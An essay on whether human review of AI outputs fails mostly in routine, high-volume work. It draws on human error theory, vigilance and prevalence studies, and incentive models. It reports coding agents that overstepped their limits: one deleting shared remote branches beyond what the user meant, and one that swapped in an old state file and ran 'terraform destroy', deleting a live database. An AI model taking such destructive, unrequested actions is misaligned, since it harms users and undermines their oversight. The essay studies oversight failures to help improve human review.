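# Whether human oversight of AI outputs fails most in routine, high-volume work

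## The claim, and what "failing most" can mean

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person checks the system's outputs or proposed actions and has the power to correct or stop them. Regulators rely heavily on it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition that draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, in which overseers monitor a system and intervene when they see a risk. Their oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, so signing off on every output is not effective if the errors still get through.

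Human oversight takes several forms. A radiologist corrects a report that an AI tool drafted. An official signs off a decision that an automated system proposed, though the European Data Protection Supervisor has warned that merely including a person in such decisions is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes (EDPS, 2025). A programmer may have to approve each action of a coding agent, an AI system that plans and carries out programming tasks by itself. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, as of March 2026 the company's agent by default asked the user to approve or refuse each command or file change before it went ahead. In August, an automated check took over most of these approvals by default on the individual and team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes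 to live systems themselves.

Programmers also review the finished code. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, the authors' employer. The developers set limits for the agent beforehand and planned the work with it, but rarely watched it run. They described doing most of their checking afterwards, going file by file through a comparison of the old and new code. If they told the agent to fix a fault, they felt they had to read everything again, because the agent might have changed other things too.

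### Where people expect review to fail

AI safety researchers have mostly worried about outputs that people cannot judge. They call this problem scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) held that language models had already passed the point where typical people could consistently evaluate their output without help. On this view, review failures occur mostly in hard cases, where a competent reviewer may be unable to judge the output even with care and time.

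The rival claim is that most failures come in routine work, meaning frequent, familiar tasks whose outputs a competent reviewer could judge correctly if they looked closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) may come closest to stating this claim in print. It argues that in AI laboratories, where AI now produces most of the new code, sheer volume threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI output exceeds what experts can understand. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues something similar for settings where the reviewing side answers for errors, review capacity grows slowly and anyone can easily submit more material. In those settings, it argues, review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity.

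A second version of the claim blames boredom rather than overload. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* says that someone who checks a model every day and never finds anything wrong will tune out, even if the rare error would be very expensive. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) illustrates this with a radiologist who, after the hundredth scan (a number not based on data), drifts from evaluating the image to confirming the machine's output. Unlike an overloaded reviewer, a bored one has time to look but doesn't use it. Hiring more reviewers should relieve overload but might do nothing for boredom, since each reviewer would see even fewer errors.

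Human oversight can fail on both routine and hard work, and the disagreement is about how much of the failure comes from each. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) observes that human supervision scales badly when an agent acts faster than a person can review or works outside the reviewer's expertise.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveys the weaknesses of a training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. It classes simple mistakes from limited time, attention or care as "tractable", and people's inability to evaluate difficult tasks as "fundamental". This influential distinction concerns what better practice could fix within that method. It doesn't settle where oversight fails most, because it doesn't measure how common each kind of mistake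 is, and a tractable problem can do a great deal of damage if nobody fixes it.

### What "mundane" runs together

People who make the rival claim often describe the risky work as mundane. The word implies that the outputs are easy to judge, frequent, and low-stakes, but work often has some of these properties without the others.

An action can be easy to judge and ordinary in form but still high in stakes, as in a case that Anthropic adapted from its internal log of agent misbehaviour. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a codebase). The agent listed the branches on the shared remote server, built a pattern to match them and issued a delete command. A user who had meant only the copies on their own machine would need no special expertise to see that the command went too far. Programmers delete things constantly, but Anthropic classes this deletion as destructive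 and irreversible.

A better-known but messier deletion happened in February 2026, when Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, was using Claude Code to move a website. He was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what exists in a "state file". Grigorev had left that file on an old computer, so Terraform began building duplicates of everything, and the agent set about removing them. It then said it would run "terraform destroy", which deletes whatever the state file lists. Grigorev recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that this seemed logical, since Terraform had created the duplicates. He let it run. He had not noticed that the agent had meanwhile swapped in an older state file, which described the live course platform. The command deleted the platform's database, including two and a half years of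 student submissions, and its automatic backups.

That command was two words long and its meaning was plain, but judging it correctly required knowing which state file was loaded. A competent reviewer could have checked, which makes the case routine in the sense defined above, although nothing in the command would have prompted the check.

In code review, too, frequent work is not always easy to judge. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues understood the agent's code only superficially and took quite a while to work out how to change a font size. Work can also be hard to follow but matter little. The same developer was content to let an agent "run wild" on prototypes for a demonstration. The definition of routine work therefore covers frequency and ease of judgement but leaves stakes open until harm is counted.

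Whether a missed error counts as routine work or a hard case depends on what a reviewer could have done, and the error alone does not show that. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports an example from David Loker, an executive at the code-review firm CodeRabbit. An AI assistant wrote code that looked valid but rested on false assumptions about the company's system. The code might have passed a quick review, and it would have taken down the database. If a reviewer had approved it, the approval would have looked the same whether they were unable to see the problem or had not looked. To tell these apart, someone has to give the same output to a competent reviewer with enough time and see whether they find the problem.

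### Ways to count failure

"Review fails most in routine work" can mean at least three things. It can be a statement about the miss rate, the share of actual errors that a reviewer lets through. It can be about the total number of errors missed. Or it can be about the total harm those missed errors do. The count follows from a simple product:

total errors missed = outputs × prevalence × miss rate

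Prevalence here is the share of reviewed items that contain an error. To see how the measures relate, suppose an organisation reviews 10,000 routine outputs and 100 hard ones in a month, with the following results.

| Invented figures | Outputs | Prevalence | Errors present | Miss rate | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Hard cases | 100 | 30% | 30 | 60% | 18 |

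Routine work has the higher miss rate and accounts for 80 of the 98 missed errors. It would account for most of them even if its miss rate were much lower. If reviewers missed only 20% of routine errors, a third of their miss rate on hard cases, they would still miss 20, against 18 in the hard cases. An experiment that finds a higher miss rate on hard tasks therefore does not refute the claim about counts.

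The count is also sensitive to error prevalence. If the routine prevalence were 0.2% instead of 1%, with everything else unchanged, routine misses would fall to 16, below the total for hard cases. Anyone who claims that most missed errors are routine therefore needs some idea of how common errors are in the work itself. A person deciding how far to trust one particular output after review needs a different figure, the share of outputs that come through review with an undetected error. In the example, that share is 0.8% for routine outputs and 18% for hard ones.

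Harm can reverse the ranking. With 80 routine misses and 18 hard ones, hard cases do more harm in total if their average missed error is more than about 4.4 times (80/18) as harmful as the average missed routine error. But a few catastrophic errors can largely determine an average. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 79 of the routine misses do one unit of harm each and the last deletes a live database and does 1,000. The routine total is then 1,079, and the 18 hard misses would have to average about 60 units each to match it.

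Changing one term of the product can also change the others. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, warns that keeping people vigilant costs more as AI error rates fall, so a better system may lower prevalence but raise the miss rate. This effect is limited where reviewers already miss most errors. In the example, halving the routine prevalence leaves 50 errors, so even a reviewer who missed every one would let through fewer than the original 80. Where reviewers initially miss perhaps 10%, halving prevalence could increase the number of missed errors, because the miss rate could more than double. Volume has no comparable ceiling. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an analysis of more than two million preprints in which authors who adopted language models raised their output by between 23.7% and 89.3%, depending on their field and background.

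### Which evidence bears on which measure

Measuring a miss rate requires knowing where the errors are, so researchers usually plant known errors in the work. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research firm running the sessions recorded whether the tester approved it. Because each session had exactly one known error, the miss rate is the share of testers who approved the command. Such a test cannot measure how common dangerous commands are in ordinary use, because the researchers chose how often they appeared.

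A miss rate alone can also make a reviewer look better than they are, since a reviewer who rejects everything misses no errors but is useless. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) therefore uses signal detection theory, which measures separately how well a person can tell errors from sound outputs and how readily they call something an error in general. This requires counting false alarms as well as misses.

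Total errors missed is harder to measure because it requires field data on all three terms. Usage records show how many outputs there were and how many were approved, but an approval isn't necessarily a miss. Anthropic reports a 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, which would be exactly right if 97% of the requests were harmless. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code and documents how their behaviour changed with experience, but that change doesn't show how many faults they missed. Surveys provide even less direct evidence of missed errors. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 3.4 times as many respondents agreed as disagreed that keeping up with code reviews had been difficult, which is good evidence of strain.

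Rechecking a random sample of approved outputs would come closer, as would tracing defects back to the reviews where they were missed. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal of this kind by Chan and colleagues. AI developers would record the defect rate and time to discovery at each level of severity, along with how much human and automated review the defective work had received. These figures would arrive late and cover only the defects that someone eventually found.

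Estimating total harm requires the number of missed errors and the severity of each. Anthropic has graded coding sessions on a scale from 0 to 10, where overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A scale like this ranks errors by severity, but a 7 isn't necessarily seven times as bad as a 1, so the scores can't be used directly in a comparison like the one with the 4.4 threshold.

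Incident reports show how much harm a single missed error can do, but they don't include the total number of cases needed to calculate a failure rate, and they overrepresent dramatic failures. A silent defect, one that passes the visible checks and gives no outward sign, may never be reported. Even in a well-documented case, accounts of the harm can differ. *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, records the Grigorev deletion as a loss of two and a half years of data. Grigorev says Amazon's support staff restored the database about 24 hours after the command ran, and his cloud bill went up by about 10%.

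## What human error theory predicts about reviewing AI work

The Danish control engineer Jens Rasmussen sorted human performance into three levels by how much conscious control it takes. The British psychologist James Reason then matched a type of error to each level, most fully in *Human Error* (1990). The result was a theory of how competent people fail at easy tasks, which safety specialists in many hazardous industries still use. It partly supports the claim that human review of AI output fails most in routine work, but it also contains the best argument against that claim.

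### One task at three levels

Suppose a doctor approves prescriptions that an AI system drafts. The errors in this example are adapted from medical cases in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of Reason's 2008 book *The Human Contribution*.

At the skill-based level, people carry out practised actions with little conscious control. A doctor who has approved thousands of AI-drafted prescriptions looks at the name, drug and dose and clicks approve out of habit. Suppose one draft says 5 milligrams where the right dose is 0.5. The doctor knows the right dose and means to check it, but is thinking about the next patient and approves the draft. James Reason called this a slip, because the plan was right but misplaced attention caused an error in carrying it out. If the doctor had missed the dose by taking a phone call halfway through and then resuming one line too far down, the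 error would have been a lapse, which is a failure of memory.

Rule-based performance begins when the doctor notices a problem and has a ready-made solution for it. If the patient has kidney disease, for example, the doctor can use a formula to adjust the dose. Approving a harmful dose because the formula doesn't fit the drug is a rule-based mistake. Reason's own example of misapplying a good rule is a family doctor who, during a flu epidemic, fails to see that a feverish child has meningitis. People also make rule-based mistakes by applying rules that were bad to begin with.

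At the knowledge-based level, the doctor has no rule to apply. The patient takes a combination of drugs that no guideline covers, and the doctor has to use general pharmacology to work out how they interact, perhaps without knowing a crucial fact. A wrong conclusion here is a knowledge-based mistake.

The levels describe what the reviewer is doing, however sophisticated the AI's error is. A distracted doctor can miss a subtle drug interaction as easily as a misplaced decimal point. So slips also occur in difficult material, though they are the typical failure in routine work, where the reviewer could have judged the output by looking. Knowledge-based mistakes belong mostly to hard cases. Rule-based mistakes occur in both kinds of work, because a competent reviewer with more time would sometimes see that the rule didn't fit and sometimes wouldn't. The rival claim therefore doesn't follow directly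 from Reason's categories.

### How attention goes missing

Reason became interested in slips one afternoon in the early 1970s, when he spooned cat food into a teapot. Darby (2014), in *Error Messages*, recounts that he was about to put in the tea leaves when his cat howled for its dinner. Both jobs were habits in a familiar kitchen, and Reason saw that the slip was far from random. Spooning something into a container had carried over from one routine to the other. He went on to collect many more cases, and Pidgeon, Lieven and colleagues (2026), in *James Reason*, a memoir for the British Academy, describe how he recruited staff and students to record "actions not as planned" in diaries.

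Reason's explanation starts from the limits of attention. Practice lets a person run a routine while thinking about something else, and this mostly works well. But at points where the routine could branch, the person needs to check briefly that they are still doing what they intended. If a worry or a distraction has taken their attention at that moment, they tend to continue along the most familiar path. Reason called these errors strong habit intrusions and put them at about 40% of all absent-minded slips. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker. The top deck hit a low railway bridge and six people died. The driver told the inquest that it had not been in his mind that he was driving a double-decker.

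Reviewing has a branch point of this kind, where the reviewer approves or rejects. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve the great majority of its requests, so they have practised approving far more than rejecting.

Practice also makes perception coarser. In familiar tasks, Reason wrote, people sometimes accept "a crude match to what is expected". Train drivers used to a green signal at a particular spot have occasionally seen a red one there as green, and Reason connected such errors with the Harrow rail disaster of 1952. He also listed conditions under which inspectors miss defects. They may be interrupted before they reach the defect, finish the inspection while tired, hurried or preoccupied, or not expect a problem in that place. They may also find one defect and miss another close to it, so a reviewer who has just corrected an error in an AI draft may still miss one in the next line.

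Failed checks in aviation closely resemble failed reviews of AI work. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, observers on 60 flights recorded 899 deviations from procedure, including 391 in monitoring and 194 in the use of checklists. Not all of these were errors. On one flight, however, the first officer forgot to put the pressurisation system into flight mode, a step that only a few of the airline's aircraft required. The pilots then worked through two more checklists that both included the relevant panel settings, and did not notice the mistake. Any pilot could have read the panel correctly. The repeated checks may have failed because each checklist had itself become a routine.

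An ordinary absent-minded slip can have fatal consequences. James Reason complained that managers, journalists and lawyers assume a fatal outcome must come from a monumental blunder. This supports leaving stakes out of the definition of routine work, because the same lapse of attention can lead a reviewer to approve a harmless edit or the deletion of a database.

Accidents also result from deliberate rule-breaking. Reason had to add this as a separate category, violations, after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. An operator's slip there left the reactor running at too low a power, but the operators then chose to continue their test against the safety procedures. Pidgeon and colleagues recall that in Reason's research on driving, rule-breaking predicted accidents better than the slips and lapses that interested him more.

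A reviewer of AI work who opens a file, reads it absently and misses the error has made a slip. One who approves the file unopened has taken a deliberate short cut, closer to what Reason called a routine violation. Darby reports that Reason thought such short cuts persist because their benefits are immediate and their drawbacks remote. Both approvals look the same in the log. Reminding people to concentrate might help the inattentive reviewer, but it doesn't address the problem with the one who decided that looking isn't worth it.

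### How common each error is, and how often people notice

In *Human Error*, Reason devotes a chapter, *The detection of errors*, to how people discover their own errors and recover from them. The figures usually quoted with his classification of errors appear in *Human Error Types* (2024), an entry in SKYbrary, an online reference work on aviation safety. The entry lists Reason's book as further reading but gives no page or study for the figures.

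| Level of performance | Share of all errors | Share that people detect themselves: average (range) | Share detected and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 61% | 86% (75–95%) | about 70% |
| Rule-based | 27% | 73% (50–90%) | about 50% |
| Knowledge-based | 11% | 70% (50–80%) | about 25% |

Combining the first two columns gives the number of undetected errors. Of 100 errors, people would miss about 8.5 skill-based ones, 7.3 rule-based ones and 3.3 knowledge-based ones. Slips are the easiest errors to detect, but they are so common that they still form the largest group of undetected errors. They make up less than half of the total, however, so the claim that *most* undetected errors arise in routine work holds only if a good part of the rule-based mistakes count as routine too.

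The experiments of the period were small, and their results don't agree closely enough to support precise conclusions. In 1984 Carl Martin Allwood had 16 people solve two statistics problems while thinking aloud. They noticed 87% of their execution errors but only 52% of their errors in choosing a method. In 1987 Antonio Rizzo and colleagues had 16 people work with a database under two conditions. The participants caught 1,097 of their 1,277 errors, or 86%. Under one condition they missed similar shares of each type: 16% of slips and lapses, 14% of rule-based mistakes and 18% of knowledge-based mistakes. Under the other, they missed 5%, 6% and 32%. The extra difficulty of noticing knowledge-based mistakes seems to depend heavily on the task.

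The shares of each error type transfer even less well between settings, because an experimenter who sets mostly routine problems will record mostly slips. Workplace data help a little. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety bureau, found that skill-based errors were the most common unsafe act by aircrew in both Australian and American accidents, ahead of decision errors. Because that comparison includes only accidents, it shows that slips often contribute to serious outcomes, but not how often a slip leads to one.

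The kind of work that produces the most errors is also not necessarily the least reliable. In Reason's comparison of error types, which the blog post *Human Error* (2005) reproduces, skill-based errors are numerous but rare relative to the opportunities for them, while mistakes are few but frequent relative to their opportunities. Alan Hobbs and Ann Williamson tested this in *Skills, rules and knowledge in aircraft maintenance* (2002). They collected 99 errors from 72 aircraft mechanics and watched 25 mechanics at work to estimate how many opportunities there were for each kind of error. Skill-based work had the fewest errors per opportunity, and knowledge-based work had the most.

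Hobbs and Williamson concluded that efforts to reduce error are best concentrated on the rule-based and knowledge-based parts of a job, which counts against moving attention towards routine work. But their recommendation doesn't follow from the error rates alone. If the routine part of a job has a low error rate but still produces most of the errors, a measure that takes few resources and prevents half of them may do more good than one that takes many and makes hard problems a little easier.

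### Error rates in the HEART method

Engineers who assess hazardous plants need to estimate the probability of human error. One of their standard tools is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Jerry Williams proposed in 1985. An analyst picks the generic task type closest to the job in question, takes its nominal error probability, and multiplies it by a factor for each condition that makes errors more likely.

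Williams gives a nominal error probability of 0.02, or one error in 50 attempts, for a routine, highly practised, rapid task needing little skill. The probability is 0.09 for a fairly simple task done rapidly or given scant attention, and 0.16 for a complex task requiring a high level of comprehension and skill. A complex task is therefore eight times as error-prone per attempt as a routine one, but a simple task given scant attention has more than half the error rate of a complex one.

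With these numbers, whether reviewers miss more routine errors or more hard ones depends on how much attention they give the routine work. In the invented example given earlier, reviewers face 100 routine errors and 30 hard ones a month. If they missed 2% of the routine errors and 16% of the hard ones, they would miss 2 routine errors and about 5 hard ones. If they gave the routine work scant attention and missed 9% of its errors, they would miss 9 routine errors, which would be most of the errors missed. Williams did not derive his probabilities from people checking AI output, and the true miss rates could be far higher.

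The multipliers are also relevant to the dispute over whether overload or boredom harms routine review more. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, checked HEART against about 25,000 papers, abstracts and other sources, of which 180 papers met their criteria. They report that time pressure makes an error about 11 times as likely and boredom about 1.4 times. Distraction makes an error two to four times as likely. Applied in full, time pressure would raise the error probability for a routine task from 0.02 to 0.22, which is above the nominal probability for a complex task. Boredom would raise it to 0.028.

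At face value, this supports volume over monotony as the explanation, but the evidence has limits. Williams was checking his own method, and his firm helped fund the work. Bell and Williams say that specialists lack good numbers on tasks with little intrinsic meaning, and that technology is making some jobs more boring. The boredom factor also depends on how an analyst classifies the task. If a bored reviewer has mostly stopped paying attention, the right comparison may be between the nominal figures of 0.02 and 0.09, which differ by a factor of 4.5.

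Time pressure also makes hard cases worse, and reviewers of hard cases are more likely to be unfamiliar with the task, which makes an error about 17 times as likely. HEART therefore supports the claim that neglect can make easy work surprisingly unreliable, but not the stronger claim that hard outputs are safer to review than routine ones.

### From making errors to catching someone else's

Reason's data concern people's own errors and whether they notice them. Applying the data to someone checking an AI system's work is an inference, and parts of it are shaky.

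The main difficulty is that people catch their own slips using information a reviewer may not have. Someone who reaches for the salt and picks up the sugar knows what they were trying to do. In *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994), Abigail Sellen examined nearly 600 errors from a diary study and classified how people noticed them. Only about 16% of errors in her diary research required another person to step in. People caught many of the others by comparing what they did, or the result, with what they had intended or expected.

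The person who approves an AI output never planned the individual steps, so comparing the output with their own intention is a weaker check, and how much weaker depends on the reviewer. A programmer who asked an agent to clean up old branches can at least compare the command with the result they intended. An official working through a queue of automated decisions has no intended result for any of them. An intention can also mislead the reviewer. Grigorev wanted to remove duplicate infrastructure, and the command that deleted his database looked like a sensible way to do it.

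The experiments by Allwood and by Rizzo and colleagues give a more specific reason for doubt. Participants detected most of their slips through sudden recognition, usually without a suspicious result to prompt them. They detected many of their knowledge-based mistakes because a result looked odd. Unprompted, deliberate checks accounted for only 2% to 10% of each main error type, and routine review consists largely of such checks. The figures are low partly because participants had already found many errors in other ways. Still, systematic checking contributed little to the high detection rates for slips, and there is no good reason to expect a reviewer of routine AI output to catch 86% of its errors.

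Fluent writing removes another cue. A tired human colleague often leaves signs of carelessness, such as a half-finished sentence, but an AI system can state a wrong dose in perfect prose. Omissions are a particular worry. Reason thought they were probably the most common type of human error, because an action can be left out at any stage from planning to checking. When an AI draft leaves out a necessary warning, the reviewer sees nothing wrong on the page and has to remember what should have been there.

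A reviewer has one advantage over the person who made the error, which is an outside view. Reason's comparison of error types describes mistakes as hard to detect, often only with outside intervention. Someone who has reasoned their way to a bad plan tends to find it convincing. Human oversight is meant to provide that intervention. The advantage should be greatest where the reviewer knows the subject and forms a view before seeing the AI's answer. Seeing the answer first may pull their judgement towards it, a bias psychologists call anchoring.

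Some specialists would object to classifying errors by what happened in one person's head. Read, Shorrock and colleagues (2021), in *State of science*, argue that their field should move from individual human error towards the failure of whole systems. Reason sympathised with this view. He pointed out that in British studies a few signals accounted for a very large proportion of the cases in which trains passed a red light. That pattern suggests badly placed signals more than bad drivers. Similarly, if many reviewers miss the same kind of AI error on the same screen, calling each miss a slip may be accurate but misplace the blame. The theory of slips is still useful for predicting where people will fail, as long as nobody takes it to mean that the reviewers should simply have tried harder.

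### When reliable automation weakens its overseers

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation changes the reviewer's ability, which the discussion so far has treated as fixed. She was writing about industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left operators to monitor the machinery and take over when it failed. Operators who rarely control a process by hand lose the skill to do so and lose track of the process's current state, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. Citing laboratory research on vigilance, Bainbridge also doubted that even motivated people could watch for long when almost nothing happens.

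Bainbridge's argument covers both routine and hard work, so it is a mistake to cite her only on routine work. People monitor ordinary operation poorly because their attention lapses. Their loss of skill shows up mostly in unusual emergencies, which are already hard cases.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend her argument to AI agents. They argue that long use of these systems wears down the abilities oversight needs, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They describe users who approve one request after another until they stop paying close attention, a pattern known as approval fatigue. They also describe people who take fluent style or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and experienced developers who assume that an agent's plan faithfully represents what it will do or that code must be correct if it passes its tests.

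Each of these shortcuts is reasonable most of the time, so relying on one resembles a rule-based mistake more than a slip. A developer who trusts passing tests is applying a rule that usually works to a case where it doesn't. Reminding the developer to pay attention might not help, since they may already be paying attention to the test results.

Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop. AI developers may use people's approvals and ratings as training data. If overseers have become careless, their approvals would train later systems to a careless standard, and later overseers would review outputs made to that standard.

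The paper is a position paper, and its evidence varies in strength. Some of its evidence about coding agents comes from 17 interviews by Dhanorkar, Passi and colleagues, which show how developers describe their own checking but not how many errors they miss. The evidence on lost skill comes from several kinds of automation and AI use, and the paper describes a finding of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with language models as initial. The paper does not try to separate failures in routine work from failures in hard work. It complains of three different problems, which may all be real: agents produce more material than anyone can follow, judging that material takes expert knowledge, and the approval loop is stultifying.

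If overseers do lose skill, some reviews that were once easy become difficult for them. A programmer who has not written a database query for two years may be unable to judge one that they would once have corrected at a glance. A competent reviewer would still find the task routine, but the organisation no longer has one. Its records would not show this, because the approval would carry the same job title as before.

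### Paying people to look

None of this explains why a reviewer with intact skills and plenty of time would decide not to use them. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at Wharton, offer an economic answer that they call the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) generalises their result with a simple model. An AI system makes an error with probability *p*. A person who puts in effort *e* catches an error, when there is one, with probability *q(e)*. The final output is wrong only if both fail:

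probability of a wrong final output = *p* × (1 − *q(e)*)

Suppose the employer can't observe effort and pays a bonus whenever the final output is correct. When *p* is small, the reviewer will almost always earn the bonus without looking. Checking pays only in the rare case where the AI was wrong and the check catches it. For an honest check to be worth the reviewer's while, the bonus has to be at least

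cost of checking ÷ (*p* × increase in the chance of catching an error)

Suppose checking an output takes $1 worth of a reviewer's effort and raises the chance of catching an error from zero to 80%. If the AI errs on 10% of outputs, the bonus for a correct output must be at least $12.50 to make checking worthwhile for the reviewer. The minimum rises to $125 at an error rate of 1% and $1,250 at 0.1%. The employer would owe this bonus on nearly every output, since nearly all are correct even without a check. These figures are invented and assume that the employer can't recover the money through fines or a very low basic wage. More generally, if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

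An employer might reasonably stop checking when errors become rare enough, since there is less to gain. Paradoxically, the employer may stop checking even where human review would still produce the best outcome. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a rational manager might then delay adopting the better AI, accept its occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

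The model reaches the same conclusion as the rival claim without relying on attention, fatigue or boredom. Its reviewers skip checks because they work out that checking isn't worth the effort. The model also gives a reason to expect this problem especially in routine work, where AI systems tend to be most accurate. Hard outputs take more effort to check and the check is less likely to succeed, which gives reviewers less reason to check them. But if hard outputs are wrong 30% of the time and routine ones 1%, checking a hard output would have to take more than 30 times as much effort per unit of extra detection before reviewers needed a larger bonus to check it than to check a routine one.

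It is uncertain how well this describes real reviewers. Few doctors or programmers earn a bonus for each correct output, and many would be ashamed to sign something they hadn't read. Knowledge at Wharton argues that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but this conclusion comes from a theoretical model that includes no measurements of vigilance. The mechanism needs only a weak form of the assumption about incentives, though. A reviewer whose manager counts completed reviews, and who never hears about the errors they missed, has much the same incentive without any bonus.

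Bastani and Cachon's work also suggests that organisations do better with AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others than with AI that is uniformly good. People can then direct their effort to the weak spots, which is sensible and saves money. It also means that when an error occurs in a strong area, the reviewer will have been told, correctly, that errors there are unusual.

### Predictions

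These arguments lead to seven predictions that evidence on AI review could bear out or contradict.

1. In routine work, most missed errors will come from checks that reviewers skipped or made without attention. If a researcher returns the same output and says that it contains an error, most of the reviewers who approved it should be able to find the problem. If they still can't, the case was harder than it looked.

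2. Routine work will produce more missed errors than hard cases where it contains many more errors to begin with and reviewers give it little attention. Where routine errors are very rare, or reviewers stay attentive, hard cases could produce more.

3. For any single error, the chance of detection will be lowest when it is a mistake on a hard problem. This runs contrary to the rival claim if that claim concerns miss rates. It follows from Reason's account of how people detect mistakes, and the error rates for complex tasks in HEART and in aircraft maintenance point the same way. An experiment in which reviewers missed *more* errors on easy tasks than on hard ones would therefore be a surprise for human error theory, and strong evidence for the rival claim.

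4. Time pressure will increase misses more than boredom does. This is the least secure of the seven, given how little good data there is on boredom.

5. As an AI system becomes more accurate, reviewers will miss a larger share of its remaining errors. Habit, expectation and incentives all push in this direction, and researchers can test it by changing the prevalence of errors while keeping the errors themselves the same.

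6. Reviewers will miss errors that resemble a normal output, and necessary things that the AI left out, more often than errors that look strange. The appearance of an error will matter more than its importance, so a fluent paragraph with a dangerous dose may get through while a harmless formatting fault does not.

7. Reviewers who rely on AI for months or years without practising the underlying work will get worse at judging its output, even when they try. The decline should show first on difficult material, and paying them more to look will not reverse it.

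## Laboratory experiments on rare faults and long watches

Decades before anyone reviewed AI output, psychologists studied how people miss rare signals. In a laboratory, they can change the length of a watch or the rarity of a signal without changing anything else, which is hard to do in a working hospital or software firm.

### Time on watch

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to look hard, but they missed more blips as the patrol went on. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) reports that the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why.

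*Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* describes Mackworth's clock test, in which participants watched a pointer move round a blank face in short, regular steps for two hours and responded whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. Their accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this fall in detection over time the vigilance decrement. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a research review written with tank crews in mind, reports that in many later experiments the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

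As a watch goes on, people detect fewer signals, but they also raise fewer false alarms. In many studies they could tell signals from non-signals as well at the end as at the start, but had become less willing to report one. The National Academies review suggests that they may have learned how rare signals were. Sensitivity seems to decline mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a rapid stream of events. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) criticizes many vigilance studies for reporting only detection rates, which cannot show whether people became less sensitive or less willing to report.

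Researchers also disagree about how general the decline is. When Harry Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, their performance fell from the first signal. Jack Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, though the participants missed many signals throughout. In another experiment, people who had practised until detection became automatic performed steadily for the whole session. Steady performance therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer is checking well, and shortening their shift might not prevent most of their misses.

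The pace of non-signals seems to matter more reliably. When they arrive faster, people detect fewer signals and their detection rate falls more steeply over time, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. This fits the version of the rival claim that attributes failures to volume, although watching rapid flashes on a screen is very different from working through a queue of documents. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (2020) questions how far vigilance research applies to offices, since many of the laboratory tasks are boring and demand little work.

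### Rare targets

In a typical vigilance experiment, the signal disappears after a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) points out that an X-ray image stays on the screen until the viewer moves on. An AI draft does the same, so visual search experiments in which people can look for as long as they like are closer to AI review in this respect.

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search displays somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This rise in misses as targets become rarer is called the prevalence effect.

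Radiologists may also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a test case. They missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing that it was a study, and missed 12%.

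The second reading directly tests whether the 15 missed cancers were too hard to see. In the laboratory, all six radiologists found seven of them, so about half of the misses were cancers that a competent reader catches when looking closely. The other eight were harder, since at least one radiologist found each of them but not all six did.

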